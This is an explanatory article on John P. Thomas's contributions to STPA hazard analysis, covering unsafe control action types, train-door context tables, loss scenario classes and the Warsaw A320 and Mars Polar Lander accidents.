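# John P. Thomas on unsafe control actions and loss scenarios in STPA hazard analysis

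## Accidents in which no part fails, and Thomas's part in STPA

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before they build it. The analysis covers machines, software, and the people and organisations that run them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), originated the method. John P. Thomas, who wrote his doctorate under Leveson and still works at MIT, gave its central steps a formal structure. In those steps, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to danger when a person or program gives or withholds them in the wrong circumstances. They also look for loss scenarios, which explain how such commands come about or how harm can occur without them. Many older methods start from parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in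 which the parts work as their designers specified. Thomas has used a 1993 landing at Warsaw to introduce this idea.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, came in to land at Warsaw in heavy rain while a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. The crew therefore flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked to the right against a crosswind. According to the official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the right main landing gear first touched the ground 770 metres down the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

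An A320 has three main means of stopping. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Reverse thrust in flight is dangerous, so the aircraft's software kept the reversers locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers had a similar lock. The commission's account gives these conditions and times:

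| Device | Condition for operating | Time after first contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear strut, or wheels on both main gears above 72 knots | Fully out after about 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | At least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear strut | Began to move after about 12 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main gears above a minimum speed | Began to work after about 13 seconds |

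For nine seconds, the left gear carried too little weight and its wheels turned too slowly to meet any of these conditions. The extra speed made this worse because, as Peter Ladkin explains in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, which he transcribed, a faster aircraft keeps more lift and so stays buoyant over the runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact and moved the reverser levers to full within about four seconds. Neither took effect, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

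The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one passenger died, 51 people were seriously injured and five had minor injuries. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 more metres of runway to stop. It had covered 755 metres between the first touchdown and the second, so braking earlier could well have stopped it on the runway, although brakes work poorly on wheels that carry little weight.

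Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the same casualties and the same nine seconds, and says the software "operated exactly as designed, no failure!" His slides are less precise about the mechanism. They list the load and the wheel speed together, as if the software required both, but in the commission's account either one would have released the spoilers, and the reversers depended on load alone. The slides also give the wheel brakes a delay of four seconds, which the commission counts from the second touchdown. These discrepancies don't affect his point that the software did not fail. The remedy he reports is consistent with that point, since Airbus repaired nothing and instead changed a requirement, lowering the threshold from 6.3 tons to 2.

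### Failure, hazard and loss

In his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) adopts Leveson's narrow definition of failure, in which a component fails when it does not or cannot perform the function its requirements specify. The braking software at Warsaw did not fail in this sense, because it met its requirements and the problem was in the requirements themselves.

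A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system want to prevent, such as death, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in its surroundings. One example in the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) is an aircraft leaving its designated runway or taxiway. At Warsaw, the hazard was the aircraft leaving the runway, the embankment was the dangerous condition in its surroundings, and the losses were the deaths, injuries and wrecked aircraft. The same hazard might have killed nobody if the ground beyond the runway had been open and level.

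The handbook separates the two because designers can control the hazard but often cannot control the surroundings. An aircraft maker cannot move an embankment in Poland, but it can require that deceleration begin within a set number of seconds after landing and reach a set minimum rate. The handbook derives such a constraint. The A320's ground test enforced a different one, that reverse thrust must not come on in the air. In a fast, banked landing on a wet runway, that test kept the aircraft from meeting the deceleration constraint.

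Leveson calls this kind of event a component interaction accident, meaning one that arises from how components interact, possibly with no failure in any of them. Warsaw fits the description well on the technical side. The manual's advice to add speed was reasonable in windshear, banking into a crosswind is an ordinary technique, and waiting for weight on both struts guards against reverse thrust in flight. Together they left the aircraft on the runway for nine seconds with almost nothing to slow it.

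The crew's role makes the case less clear. Leveson's definition counts people as components, and the Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause of the accident, with the aircraft's design as an influence on them. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots against a limit of 10, the cockpit display showed the wind, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. On a strict reading, the crew was a component that did not meet its requirements. The tower's outdated wind data and the lack of any way in the manual to work out the landing distance at the higher speed help explain this. It is safe to say that no software or hardware failure explains the late braking, but not that the accident as a whole involved no failure.

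Many accidents involve both a part that fails and a part that works as specified but contributes to the harm. Thomas's slides also describe a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008, killing four people, after its tyres disintegrated during take-off. The debris damaged the sensors that verify that the landing gear is on the ground, and the computer, working as its designers had specified, then blocked the pilots' command for reverse thrust. A hazard analysis method that could handle only one of these two causes would be of limited use.

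### Once round the control loop

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), handles both halves by treating safety as a control problem. In this model, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, and a broken part is one of several ways this can happen. The model's basic unit is a feedback loop, which the software at Warsaw illustrates.

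The *controller* is the person, program or organisation that issues commands. Here it is the program that governs the spoilers and reversers. A controller holds a *process model*, a picture of the thing it controls and its surroundings. Thomas calls the contents "beliefs" for both software and people, though in software they are usually stored variables. In the thesis, a process model covers the current state of the process, its desired state and the ways it can change. The belief that mattered at Warsaw was whether the aircraft had landed.

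The *control algorithm* uses the process model to select a command. For the reversers, the rule was roughly to release them if the pilot had selected them and the aircraft was on the ground. The command, "deploy reversers", is the *control action*. It acts on the *controlled process*, which is the reversers and, through them, the motion of the aircraft. *Feedback* from the controlled process then updates the process model. The feedback for "landed" came from switches on the struts and, for the spoilers, also from wheel speed.

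So the loop ran correctly at every point and still produced the wrong result. The feedback was an accurate reading of the load on the struts, but the software needed to establish whether the aircraft was on the ground and had to stop, and load on both struts was a poor indicator of that.

The pilots were also controllers, and their process model was wrong in the opposite direction. According to the commission, the bounce of the right gear gave them the false impression that both gears were on the runway. For several seconds the crew believed the aircraft had landed, while the software's variables indicated that it had not. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) borrows four conditions for control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of that system. The pilots had the goal but lacked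 the means because they could not override the software, which had the means but no reliable way to find out the state.

The same tutorial uses the control loop to analyse the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the lander unfolded its legs during descent, they vibrated, and sensors in the footpads sent a brief touchdown signal. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up, and the fall destroyed it. The software at Warsaw withheld a command because its feedback indicated flight, whereas the lander's software gave one because its feedback indicated ground. The same scheme covers both errors and traces each to a particular piece of information that a designer could have questioned.

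Real systems contain many such loops. STPA combines them in a *control structure*, a diagram arranged by authority, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The same box can be both a controller and a controlled process. An aircraft's automation, for example, takes commands from the crew above it and gives commands to the machinery below. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow means only that the design includes some way to send a command, not that the command will take effect. At Warsaw, the crew's selection of reverse thrust reached the software but had no effect for eight seconds.

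### The four steps

In the handbook's version, STPA has four steps. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that would rule those hazards out. They then model the control structure. In the third step they identify which of its control actions could be unsafe, and in the fourth they build loss scenarios that explain how unsafe control could occur, or how a safe command might not reach the process as intended. The results become requirements, design changes or tests. Analysts can start while the design is still rough, because the control structure can begin with one controller, one control action and one process.

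Texts from before 2018 number the steps differently. In the thesis, and in a tutorial that Thomas (2013) gave the same year, "Step 1" is identifying the unsafe control actions and "Step 2" is identifying their causes. These are now steps three and four, because the earlier texts treat the losses, hazards and control structure as unnumbered preparation. The thesis also mostly uses "hazardous control action" and "accident" where the handbook uses "unsafe control action" and "loss".

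### Who did what

Leveson published STAMP in 2002, developed it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), and built STPA on it. The control loop, the control structure and the view of safety as control all come from her work. The four types of unsafe control actions also come from it, although people sometimes attribute them to Thomas. He credits them to STAMP in his thesis and cites Leveson's book for them in his 2024 tutorial.

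By 2013, analysts had already used STPA on spacecraft, railways and missile defence, but Thomas described its application as "ad-hoc". They had the four types of unsafe control action as prompts and otherwise relied on their own judgement to fill in a table. His thesis that year, which Leveson supervised, supplied a formal structure for stating unsafe control actions and a systematic way to search for them. It also expressed the structure mathematically, so that software could do part of the search, generate requirements from the results and detect conflicts between those requirements and others.

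Thomas's work led to at least one small addition to Leveson's scheme. In early applications of STPA, analysts checked whether a command stopped too soon but not whether it went on too long. According to a footnote in the thesis, the second check became part of STPA in 2011, after Thomas's procedure had turned up unsafe control actions that earlier analyses had not found.

Leveson wrote the 2018 handbook's introductory chapter on the theory, and Thomas wrote the chapter that explains how to carry out the four steps. His other main contribution, a formal division of loss scenarios into classes, is older than its recent publicity suggests. Thomas (2024) mentions eight years of testing in his slides on the approach and lists a talk on nuclear power that he gave at MIT in 2016 as an early example. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) writes that the aim was to give scenarios a formal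 structure like the one unsafe control actions already had, so that beginners would not get stuck and reviewers could find gaps.

Thomas now directs MIT's Engineering Systems Laboratory, according to his MIT staff page, *Dr. John P. Thomas*. He also sits on the committees that write ARP4761A (safety assessment for civil aircraft), ISO 26262 (road vehicle safety) and J3187A. The last is in the same series as SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), a guide to STPA for any industry.

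## The four types of unsafe control action

A control action is unsafe if giving it or withholding it will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an airliner's autobrake, software that can apply the wheel brakes without the pilots pressing the pedals. They find four ways in which its "brake" command can be unsafe:

| Type | Autobrake example |
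| --- | --- |
| Not provided | The crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake during the landing roll |
| Provided | It brakes during a normal take-off |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts to brake too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Braking during take-off is dangerous because the aircraft may slow down when it is too late to stop safely, or never gain enough speed to fly. The other three examples all lead to the same hazard, too little deceleration on landing. In these terms, the software at Warsaw released the thrust reversers too late.

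An action can meet the "will lead to a hazard" criterion even if it doesn't cause a hazard every time. Pilots might notice the autobrake braking early in the take-off and switch it off, but the analyst still lists the action. The analyst also lists a missing "brake" command on landing, even if the pilots can brake by hand. Leveson and Thomas reason that nobody would deliberately design an autobrake to ignore landings just because a backup exists. Ideally, the analysis also takes place before anyone has chosen the backups.

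### Commands that last

The check for "stopped too soon or applied too long" makes sense only for a command with a duration. If the autobrake sends "brake" continuously for as long as the wheels should slow, the command can start on time and still end too soon. If the software instead uses two momentary commands, "start braking" and "stop braking", neither has a duration, so the analyst records the same danger as "stop braking" given too early.

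Thomas uses this equivalence in his thesis. The door controller in his main example has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. His procedure examines each one, including when the controller withholds it. Withholding a "stop" command leaves the action running, which is what "applied too long" means, so the procedure covers the cases that led to the 2011 addition to STPA's list.

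### Writing one down

A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a numbered hazard. An example with the parts in that order is "the autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off [H-4.3]". The context matters most, because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. It also has to be specific. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle "too early". He rewrites this as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, which engineers can design the system to prevent.

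Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing the context with an outcome, as in "provides the brake command resulting in a collision", or with the controller's belief, as in "provides the brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context must be the true state of the system and its surroundings.

A false belief is only one possible cause of braking during take-off, and analysts look for causes in the next step. Writing the belief into the unsafe control action excludes every other cause, such as a flaw in the control algorithm. Analysts also negate each unsafe control action to get a constraint, here that the autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off. If the constraint instead prohibited braking on a mistaken belief, it would be useless, because the software cannot distinguish its mistaken beliefs from its correct ones.

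The true state determines what information the controller needs. Thomas points out that the controller's process model must contain at least the variables that appear in the hazardous contexts.

In the thesis, the statement becomes a four-tuple, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller.
- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- Co is the context, a set of conditions that each pair a variable with a value, such as "train motion: moving".

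A tuple counts as a hazardous control action only if it can cause one of the listed hazards. T needs only two values because Thomas handles the other cases separately. He treats stopping as a separate command. For commands that the controller provides, the analyst also asks whether giving them early or late would be hazardous, and records the answer in the context or as a time limit.

Software can generate every combination of controller, type, command and context from lists of each. Engineers then remove the harmless combinations, which Thomas describes as a trimming exercise. They don't need to add any if the lists of variables and values were complete.

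### The train doors

Thomas demonstrates the procedure on train doors, using three hazards. The doors may close on a person in the doorway (H-1), they may open when the train is moving or not in a station (H-2), or people may be unable to get out in an emergency (H-3). For the command "open doors", three variables with two values each give eight contexts. The entries below expand the judgements in his context tables, and "yes" means hazardous.

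| Train | Emergency | At platform | "Open" given | Given late | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No | Only if someone is in the doorway |
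| Stopped | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An emergency here means any condition that requires people to leave the train. When the train has stopped in an emergency, opening the doors is correct, but opening them late is hazardous. At an ordinary stop, leaving the doors shut is not hazardous unless they have caught someone, because none of the three hazards covers passengers who miss their station. Analysts can add a hazard to cover that.

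The exception in the "withheld" column requires a fourth variable, whether a person is in the doorway. That doubles the table to 16 contexts, and each further two-valued variable doubles it. Thomas also breaks the variables down into sensor readings. Ten sensors with two readings each would give 1,024 contexts, too many to judge one by one.

Abstraction keeps the table small. Thomas uses one "emergency" column instead of separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas, because the doors should respond the same way to all three. Speed can take any value, but only "moving" and "stopped" matter for this command. Rows can also be merged when a variable makes no difference. For example, withholding "open" while the train is moving is safe whatever the other three variables are, so one row covers eight contexts. Merging reduces the 16 contexts to six rows. Software can build the detailed sensor-level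 table from the small one, given rules such as how the readings determine whether the train has stopped.

The values still have to cover every possibility. For a door, "open" and "closed" leave out "partly open", which is easy to overlook.

Other researchers have used the tables. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) credits the tables to Thomas and uses STPA to produce software tests.

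### From the table to a requirement

Two functions record the analyst's judgements. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC provides command CA in context Co. HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if H results when SC does not provide it. A third function, R(SC, CA, Co), is the requirement, and is true if the controller must provide the command in that context. Thomas requires two things of R, for every hazard, controller, command and context:

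1. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co). If giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not give it.
2. HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co). If withholding the command is hazardous, the controller must give it.

For the train, the first rule forbids the controller from opening the doors while the train is moving, or while it is stopped away from a platform when there is no emergency. The second rule requires the controller to open them if the train has stopped in an emergency, or has stopped at a platform with someone caught in the doorway. Neither rule covers a normal stop at a platform with nobody in the doorway, because keeping the doors closed there would not cause any of these hazards. Thomas therefore adds a function FP for commands that the system needs to do its job, and FP adds the rule that the doors open at platforms.

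If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no R can satisfy both rules. Software can search for such contexts before anyone has designed the controller. When giving and withholding the command both lead to the same hazard, Thomas treats this as a fundamental design flaw. When they lead to different hazards, two safety goals conflict. Software could settle some conflicts by ranking the hazards and accepting the lesser one, but he thinks engineers should generally change the design so that neither occurs.

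In his slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas gives the example of a moving train with a fire on board. Opening the doors exposes passengers to a fall (H-2), and keeping them shut traps passengers with the fire (H-3). He marks both choices as hazardous and adds a design decision to move the passengers to other cars, stop the train, and then open the doors.

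The thesis tables, however, mark opening the doors as hazardous and label that row a conflict, but mark keeping the doors shut on a moving train as safe in every case. The formal test therefore finds no conflict in them, and R keeps the doors shut. Marking this as safe is reasonable if passengers can reach another car and the train brakes at once, the solution Thomas suggests in the text. Without those features, passengers on a burning train cannot get out, and H-3 applies as he wrote it. An engineer who reused the table for a train with no doors between cars would get no warning of this hazard.

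The slides contain a second conflict that Thomas doesn't point out there. They mark withholding "open" as hazardous whenever the doors of a stopped train are closing on someone, wherever the train is. They also mark opening the doors away from a platform as hazardous if there is no emergency. If a passenger is caught in the doors between stations, then, both opening the doors and not opening them count as hazardous, and the requirement generated in the slides is to open them. In the thesis, Thomas raises this case and assumes that the doors should stay shut while a crew member comes to help. This small example supports using software to check for such conflicts.

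### Are four types enough?

Leveson and Thomas write that the four categories are "provably complete". They give no proof, and a published one is hard to find, but one can reconstruct an argument. In a given context, a controller either gives a particular command or does not. If a hazard follows from not giving it, the type is "not provided". If a hazard follows from giving it, the type is "provided" when every way of giving it in that context is hazardous. Otherwise some way of giving it would have been safe, and the actual command differed from that one in when it started, when it ended or what it contained. The two timing types cover the start, the order and the end.

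The remaining case is a command with the wrong content. The autobrake may brake on time but too weakly, or brake harder on one side so that the aircraft turns. Leveson and Thomas count a wrong amount and a wrong direction as subtypes of "provided". This completes the argument, though partly by definition, because "provided" now covers any fault in a command other than its timing. It would presumably also cover a command that a controller repeats too often.

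So the split between providing and not providing a command is the logical basis of the scheme, and using four types is a matter of convenience. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) treats "provided" and "not provided" as the basic types and adds timing and duration only for commands where they matter. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) also uses four types, but one is incorrect magnitude and another covers all timing errors. The handbook's types can also overlap. Opening the doors before the train has stopped is both "too early" and "provided" while the train is moving.

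Analysts can miss unsafe control actions even when the categories are complete. By the argument above, the list was already complete before 2011. Applying a command for too long is one way of providing it unsafely, but analysts still missed such cases.

A complete set of categories does not guarantee a complete list of contexts. Thomas says that his procedure depends on the analyst's choice of variables and values, and his own example seems to have a gap. His table for giving the "open doors" command omits the doorway variable and marks a late command at a platform as harmless when there is no emergency. But if the doors close on a passenger and reopen late, that looks like H-1. His table for withholding the command includes the doorway variable and marks failing to reopen the doors as hazardous. The first table covers commands given too late, but it misses this case because it has no doorway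 column.

The four types also exclude a safe command that the controller gives but that never takes effect. The thesis still lists "not provided or is not followed" as one type. By 2018 Leveson and Thomas had dropped "or is not followed" and moved those cases to the loss scenarios.

### Older lists of guidewords

Similar lists existed long before STPA. Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis) for chemical plants in 1964. A team takes a quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, and applies guidewords to it, including "none", "more", "less" and "reverse". In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York adapted the idea to software as SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, explains that SHARD's guidewords came from an existing classification of computer failures,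 to which the developers added "commission", meaning an output when a correct system would have produced none.

| STPA | SHARD | HAZOP, for a flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | Omission | None |
| Provided | Commission | No close match |
| Provided, with wrong amount or direction | Incorrect value | More, less, reverse |
| Too early or too late | Early, late | No close match |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | No close match | No close match |

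SHARD has no guideword for duration because Pumfrey treats each transmission of information as a separate event. Leveson and Thomas apply the same reasoning to momentary commands. Judged by its categories alone, STPA therefore adds little to SHARD.

The larger difference is that a SHARD team looks for deviations from what the designers intended, whereas a control action is unsafe in STPA if it leads to a hazard, whether or not the designers intended it. At Warsaw, the software released the reversers when its specification required, so there was no deviation, but the release came too late for that landing. A SHARD team could still have seen the danger by asking what would happen if the release came late. It would then have looked for causes of a deviation, and might not have questioned the specified condition for release.

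Thomas also criticises software versions of HAZOP as inefficient, because analysts have to examine harmless data flows along with hazardous ones. The same criticism applies to some extent to his own tables, which include every harmless context until an analyst removes it.

Thomas keeps early and late commands separate from the broader categories because, in his group's experience, analysts who see "too early" and "too late" spelled out often think of more kinds of hazardous control and find more causes of accidents. He gives no measurements for this. Some techniques fold these commands into the broader categories, which is possible because a late command is missing when the system needs it.

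## How false beliefs, bad feedback and failed execution lead to loss

A list of unsafe control actions tells engineers what a controller must not do, but not why it might do it. The last step of STPA looks for the reasons. Many of them involve the process model, because a controller with a sound control algorithm and working hardware will still open the doors of a moving train if it believes the train has stopped. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a process model can come to differ from reality:

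- The controller receives incorrect feedback, for example from a faulty wheel-speed sensor.
- The controller receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it. During anti-skid braking, the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment. An autobrake that takes this to mean the aircraft has stopped will withhold the "brake" command while the aircraft is still rolling.
- The feedback arrives late or never arrives, and the controller may rely on a default value in the meantime.
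- The designers never provided the feedback. Pilots in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking the brake pedals because the simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose when an aircraft stops. Without that cue, they braked harder and longer than they needed to.

An analyst who has found a dangerous belief still has to explain how it could arise. Suppose an autobrake's controller believes that a landed aircraft is still in the air. Leveson and Thomas list failed sensors as a possible cause, along with three that are not failures: wheels skimming over a wet runway, filtering that delays the speed signal, and conflicting signals in a crosswind landing. They also warn against listing such factors without the scenario that connects them, because analysts then tend to consider one broken part at a time.

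A controller can also act unsafely when its beliefs are correct. Its hardware may fail, another controller may give it an unsafe command, or its control algorithm may be wrong. In one of the handbook's examples, the crew sees a fault warning for the brake computer but leaves the computer on, because the operating procedures don't tell them to switch it off.

### Finding the dangerous beliefs

In his thesis, Thomas uses the context tables for the train doors to find which false beliefs are dangerous. In effect, he compares two rows of a table, one for the true context and one for the context the controller believes it is in. A false belief is dangerous if the controller's choice in the believed context is hazardous in the true one.

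A controller that wrongly believes the train is at a platform may open the doors above the track. Thomas writes that the opposite mistake "may not" cause any of the listed hazards, since it usually just keeps passengers waiting. But his table of dangerous beliefs includes an exception, in which the doors have caught someone at a platform and the controller may fail to reopen them because it believes the train is elsewhere.

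Based on these results, Thomas suggests that the software should treat the train as away from a platform when sensor data are missing or corrupt, and that a platform sensor should indicate "not aligned" when it fails. These defaults prevent the doors from opening above the track, but they don't help the trapped passenger, who needs other protection.

The derivation also reduces repetition, because one false belief can explain several unsafe control actions and analysts need to investigate it only once. In Thomas's example, the table lists the belief that the train is moving as a cause of three unsafe control actions. One of these looks like a misprint, so the correct count is probably two. In that entry, the controller opens the doors of a moving train because it believes the train is moving, where "stopped" would make sense.

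Thomas then applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback. A signal the controller needs may not arrive, or an incorrect one may. A correct signal may come too early, too late or out of order, and a continuous signal may stop too soon or go on too long. For the train doors, this gives 14 basic scenarios, such as "there is an emergency but the controller is not notified". The possible causes he lists for this scenario include a sensor that has deteriorated over years without an emergency, a gas sensor overwhelmed by fumes from batteries or fuel, and a sensor of the wrong kind. The resulting requirements include regular testing and replacement, and an emergency lever for people to pull.

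Thomas (2024) applies the four types again in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, this time to what happens inside the controller. The controller may not update a belief, may update it wrongly or at the wrong time, or may stop updating it too soon.

### Four scenario classes

In his tutorial *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas sorts loss scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop a good input turns into an unsafe output. He doesn't present the classes as a series of questions, but three questions are enough to separate them. Suppose that the doors of a moving train have opened:

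1. Did the doors receive an "open" command? If not, the scenario is in class 4, unsafe process behaviour.
2. If they did, did the controller send it? If not, the scenario is in class 3, unsafe control execution.
3. If the controller sent it, did its input correctly show that the train was moving? If so, the scenario is in class 1, unsafe controller behaviour. If not, it is in class 2, unsafe feedback.

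Every answer leads to a class, so the four classes together cover every way the doors could open. Thomas says the formal structure could support mathematical proofs of coverage, though his slides don't contain one. The argument from the three questions shows only that no class is missing, so analysts can still overlook causes within a class.

When a controller has a false belief, the scenario is in class 1 if the controller misread or ignored correct feedback, and in class 2 if the feedback was wrong, late or missing.

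In classes 3 and 4 the controller acts safely, so the analyst has to invert the unsafe control action. For example, "the controller opens the doors while the train is moving" becomes "the controller does not open the doors while the train is moving". The analyst then adds what goes wrong further along. In class 3, the doors receive an "open" command anyway, perhaps from another controller. In class 4, they open without receiving any command.

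If the unsafe control action is a missing command, inverting it means assuming the controller does send the command. For example, the controller sends "open" during a fire, but the command never reaches the doors (class 3), or it reaches them and they jam (class 4).

Each class takes a slightly different form for each of the four types of unsafe control action, which gives a table of sixteen forms. Thomas credits the table to his own work of 2016 and 2017 and to a 2020 MIT thesis by Rachel Cabosky. In a shortened wording, it reads:

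| Class | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Controller | Input shows the context, but the controller withholds the command | Input shows the context, but the controller gives the command | Input shows the context on time, but the controller gives the command at the wrong time | Input shows the context on time, but the controller stops too soon or goes on too long |
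| 2. Feedback | The context is true, but the input does not show it | The context is true, but the input does not show it | The context is true, but the input shows it at the wrong time | The context is true, but the input shows it for the wrong duration |
| 3. Control path | The controller gives the command, but the process does not receive it | The controller withholds the command, but the process receives one | The controller's timing is right, but the process receives the command at the wrong time | The controller's duration is right, but the process receives the command for the wrong duration |
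| 4. Process | The process receives the command but does not respond | The process receives no command but responds as if it had | The process receives the command on time but responds at the wrong time | The process receives the command for the right duration but responds for the wrong one |

The first two forms in class 2 have the same wording, but analysts fill them in with different contexts.

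Much of this predates the table. The thesis already inverts unsafe control actions, in scenarios such as "door open command not provided but door opens". Thomas points out that the 2018 handbook covers the same four parts of the loop. The formal process adds fixed wording for each scenario and an order of work. Analysts first write the scenarios in general terms and look for design changes that would prevent them, then work out detailed causes and further changes. An early design change can save them from analysing every detailed cause.

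### Mars Polar Lander in four classes

Thomas demonstrates the process on the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. He starts from one unsafe control action, in which the thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air. The classes give four scenarios:

- Class 1: the controller disables the thrusters in the air, although the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air.
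- Class 2: the lander is in the air, but the touchdown feedback does not indicate this.
- Class 3: the controller does not send the "disable" command in the air, but the lander receives one.
- Class 4: the lander does not receive the command in the air, but the thrusters stop anyway.

To find a cause for the class 2 scenario, Thomas asks what must be true if nothing has failed. If a working sensor reports touchdown, the vibration in the footpad must have exceeded the sensor's threshold, which he calls X. The danger is therefore vibration above X while the lander is still in the air, and the engineers then ask what could shake the legs in flight. Thomas's answers are the legs unfolding and the forces from the parachute opening. Neither involves a broken part, so a search limited to failures would miss both.

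The real sensors were magnetic and did not measure vibration as such. Tests showed that they could still give a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, as the Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, explains in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000). Thomas's reasoning still works if "vibration above X" stands for any leg movement that sets off the sensor.

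The JPL Special Review Board also reconstructed the software's logic. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always register as a touchdown, and one lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds might. In tests, the false signals' mean durations ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds.

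The software stored the touchdown reading in a variable and never cleared it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it began to act on the stored value and shut down the engines, even though the sensors by then correctly read "no touchdown".

So the accident fits two classes. The feedback was wrong when the false signal arose, as in class 2, but the current feedback was right when the software gave the command, as in class 1. The classes are mutually exclusive only for a single input at a single moment, and a controller with a memory can act on an input that is a minute old. The overlap does no harm if analysts work through both classes, as Thomas does.

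His class 1 remedies are a mechanical device that prevents shutdown before landing and a requirement that the software not shut down the engines without an active landing indication. He notes that the real software lacked this requirement. For class 2, he suggests checking against the radar altimeter, ignoring the touchdown sensors until late in the descent, filtering out brief signals, or using a different kind of sensor.

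The board's figures show that the filter would have been hard to get right. It would have had to reject signals averaging up to 33 milliseconds, but the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown or the lander might tip over. The engineers who corrected the code for NASA's planned 2001 lander added one line that clears the stored touchdown at each reading, which matches Thomas's software requirement for class 1.

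For classes 3 and 4, Thomas gives only general causes, such as a delayed earlier command, a command forged by an attacker, or a process that runs out of something it needs. The board's list of possible faults includes specific causes for class 4, such as a burst propellant line and propellant freezing in the lines. The board considered both possible but found no support for either.

### Did the software fail, and did it cause the loss?

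Thomas writes in his slides that the computer shut down the engines "as specified". This is true of the software specification but not of the requirements for the whole lander, which barred the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the engineers later changed to 40. The engineers did not carry this requirement over when they wrote the software specification. The software therefore appears to have met its specification but violated the lander's requirements, and whether it "failed" in Leveson's sense depends on which document counts as its requirements.

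The cause of the loss is an inference, because the lander sent no data during its descent and nobody heard from it again. The JPL Special Review Board considered 33 possible failure modes and rated seven as plausible, including a heatshield damaged by a micrometeoroid, loss of control during the descent and a landing site too rough to survive. It found "compelling evidence" for premature engine shutdown and had "little doubt" that this was the probable cause, but it could not rule out the others.

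The best evidence for premature shutdown comes from two tests on the 2001 lander, at temperatures like those on Mars. In both, at least one leg produced a false signal that would have shut down the engines. Premature shutdown is therefore very likely, provided that the lost lander was still working at that stage. Thomas presents it as fact, but his example is still useful if it didn't happen, because the defect was real and would have destroyed a healthy lander.

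### What engineers still have to supply

Software can fill in the sixteen forms from a list of unsafe control actions, but Thomas writes in the thesis that people must still supply the physical causes. In the tutorial he offers two ways to find them. Analysts can ask specialists, who in one real project took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes. For more rigour, analysts can go through a general model of a controller and ask whether the controller's responsibilities, control algorithm, beliefs, interpretation of inputs, operating mode or other inputs could explain the unsafe action.

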